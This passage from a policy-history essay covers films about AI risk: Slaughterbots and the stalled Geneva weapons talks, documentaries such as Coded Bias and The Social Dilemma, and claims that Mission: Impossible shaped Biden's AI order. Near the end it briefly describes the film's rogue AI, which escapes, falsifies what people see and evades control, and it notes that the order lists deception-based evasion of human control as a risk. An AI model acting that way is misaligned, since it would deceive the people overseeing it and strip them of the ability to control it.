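Russell (2022) traced his part in the campaign to February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask for his support. The group's main worry was that robots would kill civilians by mistake, such as children playing with toy guns. Russell came to see this emphasis as a strategic error, because the American and British delegations in Geneva could answer that automatic targeting would make weapons more precise and so protect civilians.

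Russell's own argument is about numbers. Remotely piloted drones need pilots, which limits how many an army can fly at once, but an attacker can launch as many autonomous drones as he can buy. If each is tiny and cheap, a shipping container might hold a million, and a small group could kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon. The group could also choose its victims, such as every male between 12 and 60 in a city. Russell presented this argument to the Geneva meeting in 2015, hoping to appeal to governments' self-interest. It delighted the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not the Americans and British.

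The meeting convinced Russell and other AI researchers who wanted a treaty that they needed "more than PowerPoint presentations". That July they launched an open letter calling for a ban, and 4,667 AI researchers signed it. Russell also came to believe that Terminators in the media made people see the weapons as science fiction, and that the campaign had to explain the real problem visually. The Future of Life Institute paid for a film, and Space Digital, a film and effects company, helped make it.

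### The showing in Geneva and the audience online

In *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones*, Margaritoff reported on the Geneva showing for readers interested in drones. Russell describes only one delegate's reaction. After his presentation, the Russian ambassador angrily asked, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI, however, had thought the fictional sales pitch was real.

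The ambassador's retort suggests that using fiction in a negotiation gives an opponent an easy way to dismiss the subject, though he might have said the same about a set of slides. His estimate also resembled one that campaigners had used. In 2015 Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates said the weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics thought 18 months was enough.

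The film did far better online, with more than two million views by 22 December 2017. *Drone Swarms*, a study published by the American government, reports that it reached more than 70 million views across several social media platforms by the end of 2018. Platforms may count a view after a few seconds, so 70 million views does not mean that 70 million people watched the film. But even if only one view in ten was complete, that would be seven million full viewings, over twice the number of American cinema tickets sold for *Transcendence*.

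Major news organisations covered the film, including the BBC, CNN and Fox News. Russell noticed that stills from it gradually began to replace pictures of Terminators in articles on autonomous weapons. But when Imbrie and colleagues counted American articles on AI, they found that the "Killer Robots" frame had its largest share in 2015, before the film existed. AI coverage was growing fast, so there may have been more such articles after the film even though they made up a smaller share of the total.

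### The dispute over the scenario

Paul Scharre was the film's most prominent critic. He worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and had led the Pentagon working group behind the American military's policy on autonomy in weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he granted that the film "works great" as propaganda but thought it failed badly as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four further assumptions, which he judged questionable at best and fanciful at worst. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes all four in full.

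Russell and three colleagues, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, replied in January 2018. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces much of their reply.

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell and his co-authors pointed to the Switchblade, an American drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan that was designed to kill people and was already in mass production. They also cited a swarm of 103 small drones, called Perdix, that three American fighter jets released in 2016. Neither example fully matches the film, because the Switchblade needed a radio link to an operator and the Perdix drones were unarmed. They expected an arms race to produce drones like those in the film, since an army has more reason to order thousands of drones once one person can launch them all. Their examples show that governments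 will buy small lethal drones in bulk, but not that any government wants to use them as weapons of mass destruction.

The film also claims there is no defence. Scharre called this a farce. The American government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Against the film's larger drones, which blast holes in walls for the smaller ones, he recommended several layers of protection. Russell and his co-authors replied that the real test was whether anyone could quickly develop cheap defences that covered a wide area. They cited the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. The British had every reason to find a countermeasure, but after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, their defences were at most 1.5 percent effective.

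The war in Ukraine offers a closer comparison than wartime bombers, and it partly supports both sides. *Moving Targets*, a study of drone terrorism, finds that cheap consumer drones have got past traditional defences there. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) argues that every drone can be beaten and so can every countermeasure. For example, Russia flies drones that trail an optical fibre and therefore cannot be jammed, and Ukrainians have tested a spinning length of razor wire to cut the fibres. Scharre's chicken wire is therefore a more reasonable defence than it sounds, although wire over a window does not protect a crowd in the street.

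Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands, but could not stop someone from turning a hobby drone into a crude weapon, just as they cannot stop someone from driving a car into a crowd. Russell and his co-authors replied that mass-produced drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could buy millions of the drones "if they were available on the black market". Scharre denied that they would be, so the budget does little to rebut him. The comparison with the rifle is a better argument, because the AK-47 is itself a military weapon that states have failed to keep from insurgents.

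The last assumption was that terrorists could coordinate attacks on a large scale. Russell and his co-authors thought autonomy would make this possible for the first time, by giving a small group the striking power of an army. Scharre (2018) noted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that attackers had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria. Like Russell and his co-authors, he expected more such attacks, with more drones and eventually real swarms, but he didn't think they would deserve to be called mass destruction.

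They differed most about the remedy. Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from building their own weapons and might not even cover the drones in the film, which are fairly good at hitting only their intended targets. Russell sees that selectivity as part of the horror, because it would let a killer single out an ethnic group. He and his co-authors thought the historical record favoured bans. Russell's favourite precedent is biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in 1969 after scientists warned that they would become a cheap means of mass extermination. Nixon's decision shows that a powerful state can give up a weapon out of self-interest, but it does not answer Scharre's point about people who ignore treaties.

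In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre summarized the disagreement as being as much about politics and institutions as about engineering. That seems fair. The film's full scenario needs all four assumptions to hold, so his doubts make it a poor forecast. A treaty could still be worthwhile if only some of them held, since an attack that killed a few hundred people would be bad enough.

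### The sequel

On 30 November 2021 the Future of Life Institute released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*. CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021) presented it as another film made ahead of a Geneva meeting. In the film, the weapons have become the preferred choice of any group that wants to kill many people. The film also proposes a remedy, which the first had left to Russell's closing appeal. Jones's *Special Newsletter* (2021), the institute's announcement, attributed the remedy to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. The announcement also asked readers to sign an Amnesty International petition.

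Jones responded to critics who found the first film unrealistic by saying that such weapons had since been used in battle. Jones was probably referring to Libya, where fighters used a Turkish drone called the Kargu in 2020. A United Nations report said that it and other drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Russell reads this as an autonomous attack, though "remotely" could mean that a person was in control. The current Kargu is also much larger than the weapon in the film. It is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosive.

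The sequel had more than two million views on YouTube by 8 December, eight days after its release. Scharre reported the same figure for the original after forty days, but the original may have reached it much sooner, so the sequel did not necessarily spread faster. Nobody appears to have published a count for the sequel across all platforms to compare with the original's 70 million. The first film had already introduced the word "slaughterbots", which Jones used as an ordinary noun for the weapons themselves.

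### What the talks did afterwards

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The November 2017 meetings ended inconclusively. In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty, and that year's talks also failed. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) still found little progress after more than a decade of effort.

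In August 2026, an article in Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that if fully autonomous weapons were already appearing in combat, even in limited form, people would have far less time to stop a crisis from escalating.

The most recent decision came on 21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the convention's 128 members from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The members instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the decision.

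Support for binding rules has grown nonetheless. Russell counted 30 countries in favour of a treaty in early 2022. By November 2026, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, had reached 98, although it includes states that are only open to negotiating. The increase probably owes more to years of lobbying by the campaign and the Red Cross, and to the use of drones in Ukraine, than to a film from 2017.

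In his account, Russell names no delegate or official whom *Slaughterbots* won over, though he had every reason to, and he lists public outreach among the efforts that had "yielded little progress so far". Outside the talks, Andrew Yang, who held no office, linked to the film on Twitter while running for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, and called for a global ban. In April 2018, a Swiss government centre for drones tested one detail of the film by setting off a three-gram charge against a model of a head, and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

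Opinion polls provide no clearer evidence of an effect. An Ipsos poll in December 2018 found that 61 percent of adults across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons, and Russell cites the same percentage from a later poll of 28 countries, but neither figure shows whether the film influenced anyone. Carpenter and Young's survey experiment on science fiction tested the phrase "killer robots", not this film. Even if the film had persuaded most of the delegates in Geneva, it could not have produced a treaty while the United States and Russia refused one.

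## Documentaries about AI risk and algorithmic harm, 2017–2023

At least six notable documentaries about AI came out between 2017 and 2023. *AlphaGo*, *Do You Trust This Computer?*, *iHuman* and *Unknown: Killer Robots* are mainly about advanced AI and where it may lead. *Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma* are about systems that companies and police forces were already using. Their links to laws and company decisions are better documented, but the campaigns behind most of those decisions began before the films came out.

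| Film | Director | Backing | Release | Audience figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaGo* (2017) | Greg Kohs | Made with DeepMind's cooperation | Festivals, Netflix, then free on YouTube | Tens of millions of YouTube views |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) | Chris Paine | Elon Musk paid for free streaming | A Los Angeles cinema and a free weekend online | |
| *iHuman* (2019) | Tonje Hessen Schei | Norwegian public film funding, among others | Festivals, then television and online | |
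| *Coded Bias* (2020) | Shalini Kantayya | Her own company, with grants for outreach | Festivals, virtual cinemas, public television, Netflix | |
| *The Social Dilemma* (2020) | Jeff Orlowski | His company, Exposure Labs, and partners | Sundance festival, then Netflix | 38 million households in four weeks |
| *Unknown: Killer Robots* (2023) | Jesse Sweet | Netflix | Netflix | |

Audience figures for the other four films are hard to find, and the two figures in the table measure different things. Netflix at that time counted a household as having watched a film if someone there had watched at least two minutes of it.

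### Four films about advanced AI

In *AlphaGo*, Kohs follows the DeepMind program of that name to Seoul, where in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In the second game it played a move so strange that commentators took it for a mistake. Viewers see a machine surpass people at something they had thought of as an art, and how much this upsets Lee, but the film is hardly a warning, since nobody is in danger.

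Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* is much more alarming. In an interview for the film, Musk warns that an AI could become an immortal dictator. Other interviewees include the AI researcher Andrew Ng and Jonathan Nolan of *Person of Interest* and *Westworld*, according to the distributor ROCO Films' page, *Do You Trust This Computer?*. The film opened on 5 April 2018. Musk said he was paying for everyone to watch it that weekend because he thought it important that many people see it, according to a statement in BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018). He also sent a link to his 21 million Twitter followers and wrote that nothing would affect humanity's future more than "digital super-intelligence", as Brown reported in *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*. GeekWire recommended the film as a free alternative to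 that weekend's horror film, *A Quiet Place*.

Musk had been giving this warning for almost four years, so the film was a new occasion to repeat it. The film also faced strong competition for attention from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who testified to the Senate the following Tuesday about the misuse of users' data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Paine's film covers people's trust in social networks too, but the hearing was a better story for reporters interested in that subject.

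In Schei's *iHuman*, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI worries that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". He means that human rulers could use it to stay in power forever, whereas the dictator Musk describes is the machine itself. Schei also covers surveillance in China, so her film belongs partly with the documentaries about existing systems. In November 2023, The Guardian published a short film made from her interviews with Sutskever. About two weeks later, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman with Sutskever's support, so the footage, like *The Terminator*, became more newsworthy because of events long after it was shot.

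*Unknown: Killer Robots*, directed by Jesse Sweet, came out on 10 July 2023, six weeks after the statement on extinction risk, when AI was already front-page news. The film shows a company testing drones that search buildings without a pilot. It also interviews researchers who had changed a program for finding safe medicines so that it looked for poisons. In six hours the program proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, including a known nerve agent. The researchers had published this result in 2022, so specialists had been discussing it for over a year. The film is a compact introduction to military AI, but it has no obvious link to any particular decision.

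### What Joy Buolamwini measured

*Coded Bias* follows Joy Buolamwini. In 2015, as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she built a mirror that would lay an inspiring image over the user's face. TNW's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021) recounts that the software had trouble tracking her face until she put on a white mask. Buolamwini is Black, and she wondered whether the software failed with other people like her.

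To find out, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African and three European countries to get a wide range of skin colours and nearly equal numbers of women and men. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale. Each system then had to label every face male or female. These are the percentages it got wrong:

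| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the sample but accounted for at least 61 percent of each system's mistakes. The overall results hid this because each system was right about 88 to 94 percent of the time, which a salesperson could have presented as good enough for everybody.

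Some of the African parliaments had published worse photographs, which could have produced the same pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were good and whose members varied most in skin type. Microsoft's system made errors there only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8 percent of them.

The study measured how well software guesses whether a face is male or female, a task where random guessing is right half the time. Police mostly want software that identifies people by comparing a face with a database, which Buolamwini and Gebru left to future research. The American government's standards institute took up that task in December 2019, testing software from almost 100 companies. It found that systems misidentified people of Asian or African descent 10 to 100 times more often than white people, according to VentureBeat's *IBM walked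 away from facial recognition*. Buolamwini's result on a different task was therefore a good clue to a problem with police software.

### The hearing that gave Kantayya an ending

On 22 May 2019, Buolamwini appeared before the House Oversight Committee. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she asked Congress to stop police from adopting face recognition until there were rules for it. She described a Brown University student who received death threats after software wrongly matched her to a suspect in Sri Lanka's Easter bombings. She also described Brooklyn tenants who were fighting their landlord's plan to install a face-recognition lock.

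At a congressional hearing, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked Buolamwini which people the software worked best on, going through one group after another, HuffPost reported. Kantayya ends *Coded Bias* with this hearing, where Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, was also concerned, according to Redefine's *Coded Bias Documentary Film Review*. The Daily Beast's *The Women Geniuses Taking on Racial and Gender Bias in AI* noted that the testimony had gone viral well before the film came out.

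"I didn't know I actually had a film until Joy testified before Congress," Kantayya told TNW. The hearing helped to make the film. It took place eight months before the premiere, so the film could not have prompted it.

In another strong scene from Kantayya's film, four plain-clothes police officers in London stop a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform because a camera has matched his face to someone else's. They search him and take his fingerprints before they accept that he is the wrong person. A staff member from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which was there to observe the police, explains to the boy what has happened. Democracy Now!'s *Coded Bias* (2020) broadcast the scene during the Sundance festival. By showing what happens to the boy, the scene makes drama out of a database fault, which seems to offer a director little to film.

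### Bans and company decisions

*Coded Bias* premiered at Sundance on 26 January 2020 but did not air on national television until 22 March 2021. Netflix began streaming it on 5 April. The table shows where some of the main decisions on face recognition fall relative to those dates.

| Period | Bans and company decisions |
|---|---|
| Before Sundance | San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Brookline, Northampton and Cambridge ban their own agencies from using it |
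| Between Sundance and national television | Bans in Springfield, Boston, Easthampton and Portland, Oregon; IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop or pause sales to police; Massachusetts passes limited state rules |
| After national television and Netflix | Amazon extends its pause; Worcester passes a ban |

San Francisco was the first city to ban its departments from using facial recognition, on 14 May 2019, as Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. A sponsor of Oakland's ban told CNN (2019) that more cities were very likely to follow. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) started a campaign for local bans in Massachusetts in June 2019. ACLU of Massachusetts' *5 Years of Delivering Results* (2023) lists eight local bans, four of which passed before the film premiered.

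Kantayya's film had the best opportunity to influence decisions in the middle period, but the timing makes that influence unlikely. New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) recorded IBM's announcement on Monday 8 June 2020 that it was leaving the facial recognition business and Amazon's one-year pause on police use that Wednesday. Microsoft followed on the Thursday. *Coded Bias Awards*, a page from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, dates the film's American online premiere to that day. Before then, the film had played mainly to festival audiences, and the pandemic had kept most people out of cinemas since March.

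A police officer had murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis two weeks earlier, and there were protests across the country. Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition* (2020), thought IBM's announcement had put Amazon "in political danger" because IBM made it in a letter to Congress while Congress was considering police reform. Amazon was already under pressure. In 2018 the ACLU had run photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to criminal suspects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech giants back off from providing facial recognition to police*.

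Buolamwini's research has a stronger claim to influence than the film about her. On 9 June she testified to Boston's city council in favour of a ban on facial recognition, which the council passed unanimously two weeks later. *Boston Bans Use Of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jarmanning, 2020) reported that one sponsor called the technology wildly inaccurate for people of colour. In support, it cited the error rate of up to 35 percent from Buolamwini's study. The article also quoted another sponsor's reference to a man in Michigan whom police had arrested after a false match, but it did not mention *Coded Bias*. In Coded Bias' *Activist Toolkit* (2020), written that summer, Kantayya herself attributed the companies' retreat to the scientists in her film and the protesters she could hear from her window in Brooklyn, rather than to the film.

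### What the film's own campaign added

An impact campaign is an organised effort to show a film to people who can act on its subject and to suggest what they might do. Kantayya's campaign was thorough. Her essay *Beyond Resilience* describes how her team held a screening for more than a hundred grassroots organisations and asked what they were already working on, so that the film could promote it. The campaign's toolkit explained how viewers could find out what surveillance equipment their police used and how they could press their employers for ethical rules. It also contained a declaration of data rights calling for a halt to police use of face recognition until the government supervised it. By spring 2021 the declaration had more than 800 signatures, and Kantayya was planning screenings for Democrats in Congress.

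The petition for *Coded Bias* drew eight hundred signatures, a small number for a film on Netflix. But the campaign was designed to help existing organisations rather than start a new one, and a petition may not measure its value to them. Teachers often asked to screen the film, according to the filmmakers' impact report, quoted in Sloan Film Summit's *Case Study* (2022). This suggests the film may have done more for education than for legislation.

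In January 2021 Amnesty International and other groups launched "Ban the Scan", a campaign urging New York City and New York State to outlaw government use of face recognition, as Amnesty International's *Civil Rights Groups, Lawmakers Call On NYC And NY State* (2021) announced. Kantayya supported the campaign with an online event when the film went into wider release. More than three years later the coalition was still asking for a statewide ban, according to Biometric Update's *Civil rights groups want facial recognition technology banned in New York State*. In June 2020 four Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using the technology. Congress did not pass it, and its supporters later reintroduced it.

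### *The Social Dilemma* and its actors

*The Social Dilemma* had a far larger audience. Orlowski, who had made documentaries about melting ice and dying coral, started work on it in 2018 with Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative design. Netflix released it on 9 September 2020. It claims that social media companies make money by holding people's attention, and that the algorithms they use for this encourage addiction, spread falsehoods and harm teenagers. The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* puts the film's total audience by 2025 at more than 100 million people.

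Most of the film is interviews with people who had worked at these companies. Orlowski cuts between them and a fictional family whose teenage son cannot put down his phone. One actor plays the algorithm as three men at a control panel who decide what to show the boy next. NetFamilyNews' *Beyond The Social Dilemma to social solutions* called the three men "sociopaths" and the film a polemic, not a documentary. Facebook complained that the film "buries the substance in sensationalism".

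The control panel is misleading about intent. A real recommendation system estimates which post a user is most likely to respond to and puts it near the top. It can keep a boy awake until three in the morning without any human or machine intending to. Giving the algorithm a face turns this into a story about villains, much as the Terminator does for existential risk. The family scenes are also invented, so they are not evidence that social media harms teenagers, and researchers still disagree about whether it does. These objections apply less to the interviews. In *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*, Barnet and Bossio (2020) judged the account of how companies collect personal data fairly accurate, and their main complaint was that viewers learned little about what to do.

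Kantayya also used fiction, though she drew less criticism for it. *Coded Bias* has an AI narrator inspired by HAL from *2001*. About half of the narrator's lines are real output from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users had trained to produce racist messages, and the rest are scripted.

There is little evidence that *The Social Dilemma* changed viewers. After it came out, many people wrote on Twitter that they were going to delete their social media accounts, as Digital Tattoo, a University of British Columbia project, observed, but nobody knows how many did. It is hard to find a study that questioned the same people before and after they watched the film and compared them with people who did not watch it. Such a study would be needed to separate persuasion from a selection effect, since people who chose a documentary about the harms of social media may well have been uneasy already.

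In 2023, 42 state attorneys general sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over features they said were addictive and harmful to children. The Center for Humane Technology says they directly cited *The Social Dilemma* as a catalyst, but it quotes no passage from the lawsuits, and as Orlowski's partner it has an interest in the film's success. A more direct cause was the leak of internal documents by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. The Wall Street Journal began publishing them in September 2021, including research on Instagram and teenage girls, and a group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram that November. The film may have made officials and parents readier to believe Haugen, but her documents gave the lawyers evidence they could use in court.

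Harris, too, had testified before Congress by the time the film reached Netflix, in the Senate in June 2019 and in the House in January 2020. The Psychologist (2020), whose reviewer had published a book on much of the same ground, said the film was sounding the alarm perhaps a decade late.

### Why the films about existing harms have clearer links to policy

A city council worried about face recognition can ban its own police from using it, as Boston's did, without approval from the federal government or other countries. No council could do much about the immortal dictator that *Do You Trust This Computer?* warns of. A specific demand is not enough, however. *Slaughterbots* had one, along with the backing of an established campaign, but a few powerful states still blocked the treaty.

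Campaigners on existing harms could also point to victims. Buolamwini could name the student whom software had mistaken for a terrorist, and a councillor could cite a wrongful arrest. Anyone warning Congress about superintelligence in 2018 would have had no such cases to present.

Part of the difference probably lies in record-keeping. The ACLU dates its victories because its supporters want to see results, and organisations that pay for an impact campaign want to know what it achieved. Kantayya had outreach money from one such fund, run by Firelight Media. If a minister watched *iHuman* and became worried, no one was being paid to record it.

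The size of a documentary's audience explains little about its effect on policy. *The Social Dilemma* was one of Netflix's most popular documentaries, but the evidence that it affected policy comes largely from a partner's own account. The evidence about face recognition is better because reporters and campaigners recorded the votes and the reasons for them. Those reasons were usually Buolamwini's research, false matches and the protests over Floyd's murder. *Coded Bias* documented a campaign that had won most of its victories before the film had a national audience.

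## Mission: Impossible and President Biden's order on AI

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing federal agencies on AI without a new law from Congress. Within days, newspapers and entertainment sites were partly crediting the order to his having watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which Tom Cruise fights a rogue AI. That claim rests on a single remark by an aide, and Biden's staff had been working on AI policy since well before the film opened.

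### What Bruce Reed said

The remark appears well down an Associated Press (AP) article from the morning of the signing. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) first describes months of preparation, in which Biden's science advisers devoted two meetings to AI and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the AP that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

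Boak and O'Brien only then mentioned that Biden had relaxed one weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat, by watching *Dead Reckoning*. In its opening minutes, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed, who watched the film with him, said that "if he hadn't already been concerned" about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

Reed was half joking, and he took for granted that Biden was already worried. He spoke about Biden's worry, not the order, and did not say that Biden asked his staff a question after the film, added a clause or hurried anyone along. Reed would probably have known if Biden had done any of these things, because he helped run the administration's AI policy. Three months later Reed convened the White House AI Council, a group of senior officials carrying out the order, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration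 Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). He also had a reason to tell reporters an anecdote, because it made a dry document sound exciting.

### How the story grew

The entertainment site Uproxx noted that the film trade paper Variety had "teased out" the anecdote from the Associated Press article. The anecdote made the film look much more important when it appeared without the article's paragraphs about meetings.

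Some writers stayed fairly close to Reed's account. Kilander (2023), in *Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night*, also reported the earlier meetings in The Independent. Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, wrote in Fortune that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign, but conceded that the order was months in the making and that it was unclear when he had watched the film. On Military.com, *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) attributed the claim that the film inspired Biden to a White House official, which goes beyond anything the Associated Press had quoted Reed as saying.

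Other outlets reversed his meaning. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning* presented the film as the start of Biden's concern. Best Life's *Joe Biden Issued Executive Order After "Mission: Impossible" Scared Him, White House Says* presented it as the apparent cause of the order and attributed that claim to the White House. The Sentinel, a newspaper in the Indian state of Assam, reported that Biden himself had named the film as a factor. The exaggeration was often worst in the headline. Giant Freakin Robot's *Mission: Impossible Is Shaping White House Policy Towards AI*, for example, called the film just "the icing on the cake" in its text.

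Biden's opponents used the story against him. The columnist Taylor Millard suggested that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise". The American Family Association's *Biden's AI policy is based on a movie* (2023) quoted Jake Denton, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, who thought that American AI policy was "unserious" because leaders based it on technology from "a mediocre Tom Cruise movie". An aide's light remark let Denton present a long policy process as the result of watching a film, without having to show that the film had misled anyone about AI. Critics of Terminator films seldom discuss this form of trivialization.

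### What was under way before the film opened

*Dead Reckoning* opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. The table shows what had happened by then and what came after.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
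| April 2023 | Biden meets his science and technology advisers about AI |
| 4 May 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies, and Biden joins them briefly |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman asks the Senate to regulate AI |
| 30 May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads publish the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| June 2023 | Biden meets civil society groups in San Francisco and discusses AI with Barack Obama by phone |
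| **12 July 2023** | ***Dead Reckoning* opens in America** |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments, and the White House says it is developing an executive order |
| 26 October 2023 | Biden goes over the final order with his aides |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |

The administration was interested in AI before ChatGPT. Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered* traces that interest to the Blueprint, a set of principles on matters such as biased algorithms and privacy. ChatGPT then made the subject urgent. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, which Musk signed. Keegan (2023), in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, recalled that some executives had "practically begged for regulation" that spring.

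Only one weekend fell between the opening of *Dead Reckoning* and the White House's announcement that it was developing an order. Biden could have seen the film earlier, because presidents can obtain films before release and this one had its world premiere in Rome on 19 June. Even a June viewing would have come after the spring's open letters, his session with his advisers and his meeting with the companies, so the film cannot have started the policy. It could have made Biden keener to finish the order in the three months after the announcement, or strengthened one of its provisions, but nobody has described either effect.

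The evidence for other influences on the order is stronger. *Arati Prabhakar*, a profile of Biden's chief technology adviser, says that she demonstrated ChatGPT to him about six months before the order. They asked it to explain an obscure legal case to a six-year-old and then to turn it into a song, and Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use such a tool. The profile suggests that the order might not have happened without her. The Blaze, citing NBC News, reports aides as saying that Biden also asked Obama to advise his staff, and that Obama stayed in touch with Reed and others as they worked on the order. Profiles and aides also flatter their subjects, but these two accounts at least describe people working on policy.

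The film's timing was partly luck. Paramount had first planned to release it in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, but the pandemic delayed it. By the time it opened, ChatGPT had given audiences a reason to find the Entity topical. Screenwriters were already on strike, and actors joined them two days after the film opened. Both wanted protection from studios' use of AI. *Hollywood's enduring fear of Artificial Intelligence shows no signs of letting up* (Luxford, 2023) connected that summer's screen villains with this dispute and with the news about ChatGPT. The film took about $570 million worldwide, so its story about loss of control reached a very large audience, but that audience had already been hearing about AI for months.

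### The order and the plot

The Entity is a military program that has become conscious and escaped. It can enter almost any computer network and falsify what people see and hear, and it uses human agents for tasks that software cannot do. Governments want to capture and use it, but Cruise's character, Ethan Hunt, wants to destroy it. To do that, he needs both halves of a key and access to the Entity's original code.

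Biden's order has little of this. It required cloud providers and developers of large AI models to share safety information with the government, according to *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024). It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for testing. Long passages dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud and workers' rights, all matters of algorithmic harm. Boak and O'Brien reported that labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House hard on these subjects.

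The order resembles the film in two places. It listed three abilities that could make a powerful model a serious security risk, and one was evading human control through deception. That describes the Entity well, but it also describes what worried many of the scientists who signed the extinction statement in May. The order also called for guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and in the film the Entity imitates the voice of Hunt's colleague Benji to send Hunt the wrong way. But the reason Biden gave for this concern came from his own experience rather than the film. At the signing, according to Kilander, he described watching a deepfake of himself and wondering, "When the hell did I say that?"

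The order lasted less than fifteen months. By its first anniversary, federal agencies had completed more than a hundred of the actions it required, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its requirement that companies report their safety tests. Three days later he ordered officials to look for policies made under it that hindered American AI. By June 2026 Trump had signed another AI order. In The CyberWire's *Caveat 6.11.26* (2026), the analyst Ethan Cook called the new order "much more watered down" than an earlier version that would have set up federal oversight of new models. He thought people around the president who opposed regulation had pushed back.

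### Reagan and *WarGames*

Forty years earlier, another president had watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager dials into what he thinks is a games company and starts a game of nuclear war. He has actually reached a military computer that learns by playing, and it tries to launch real missiles.

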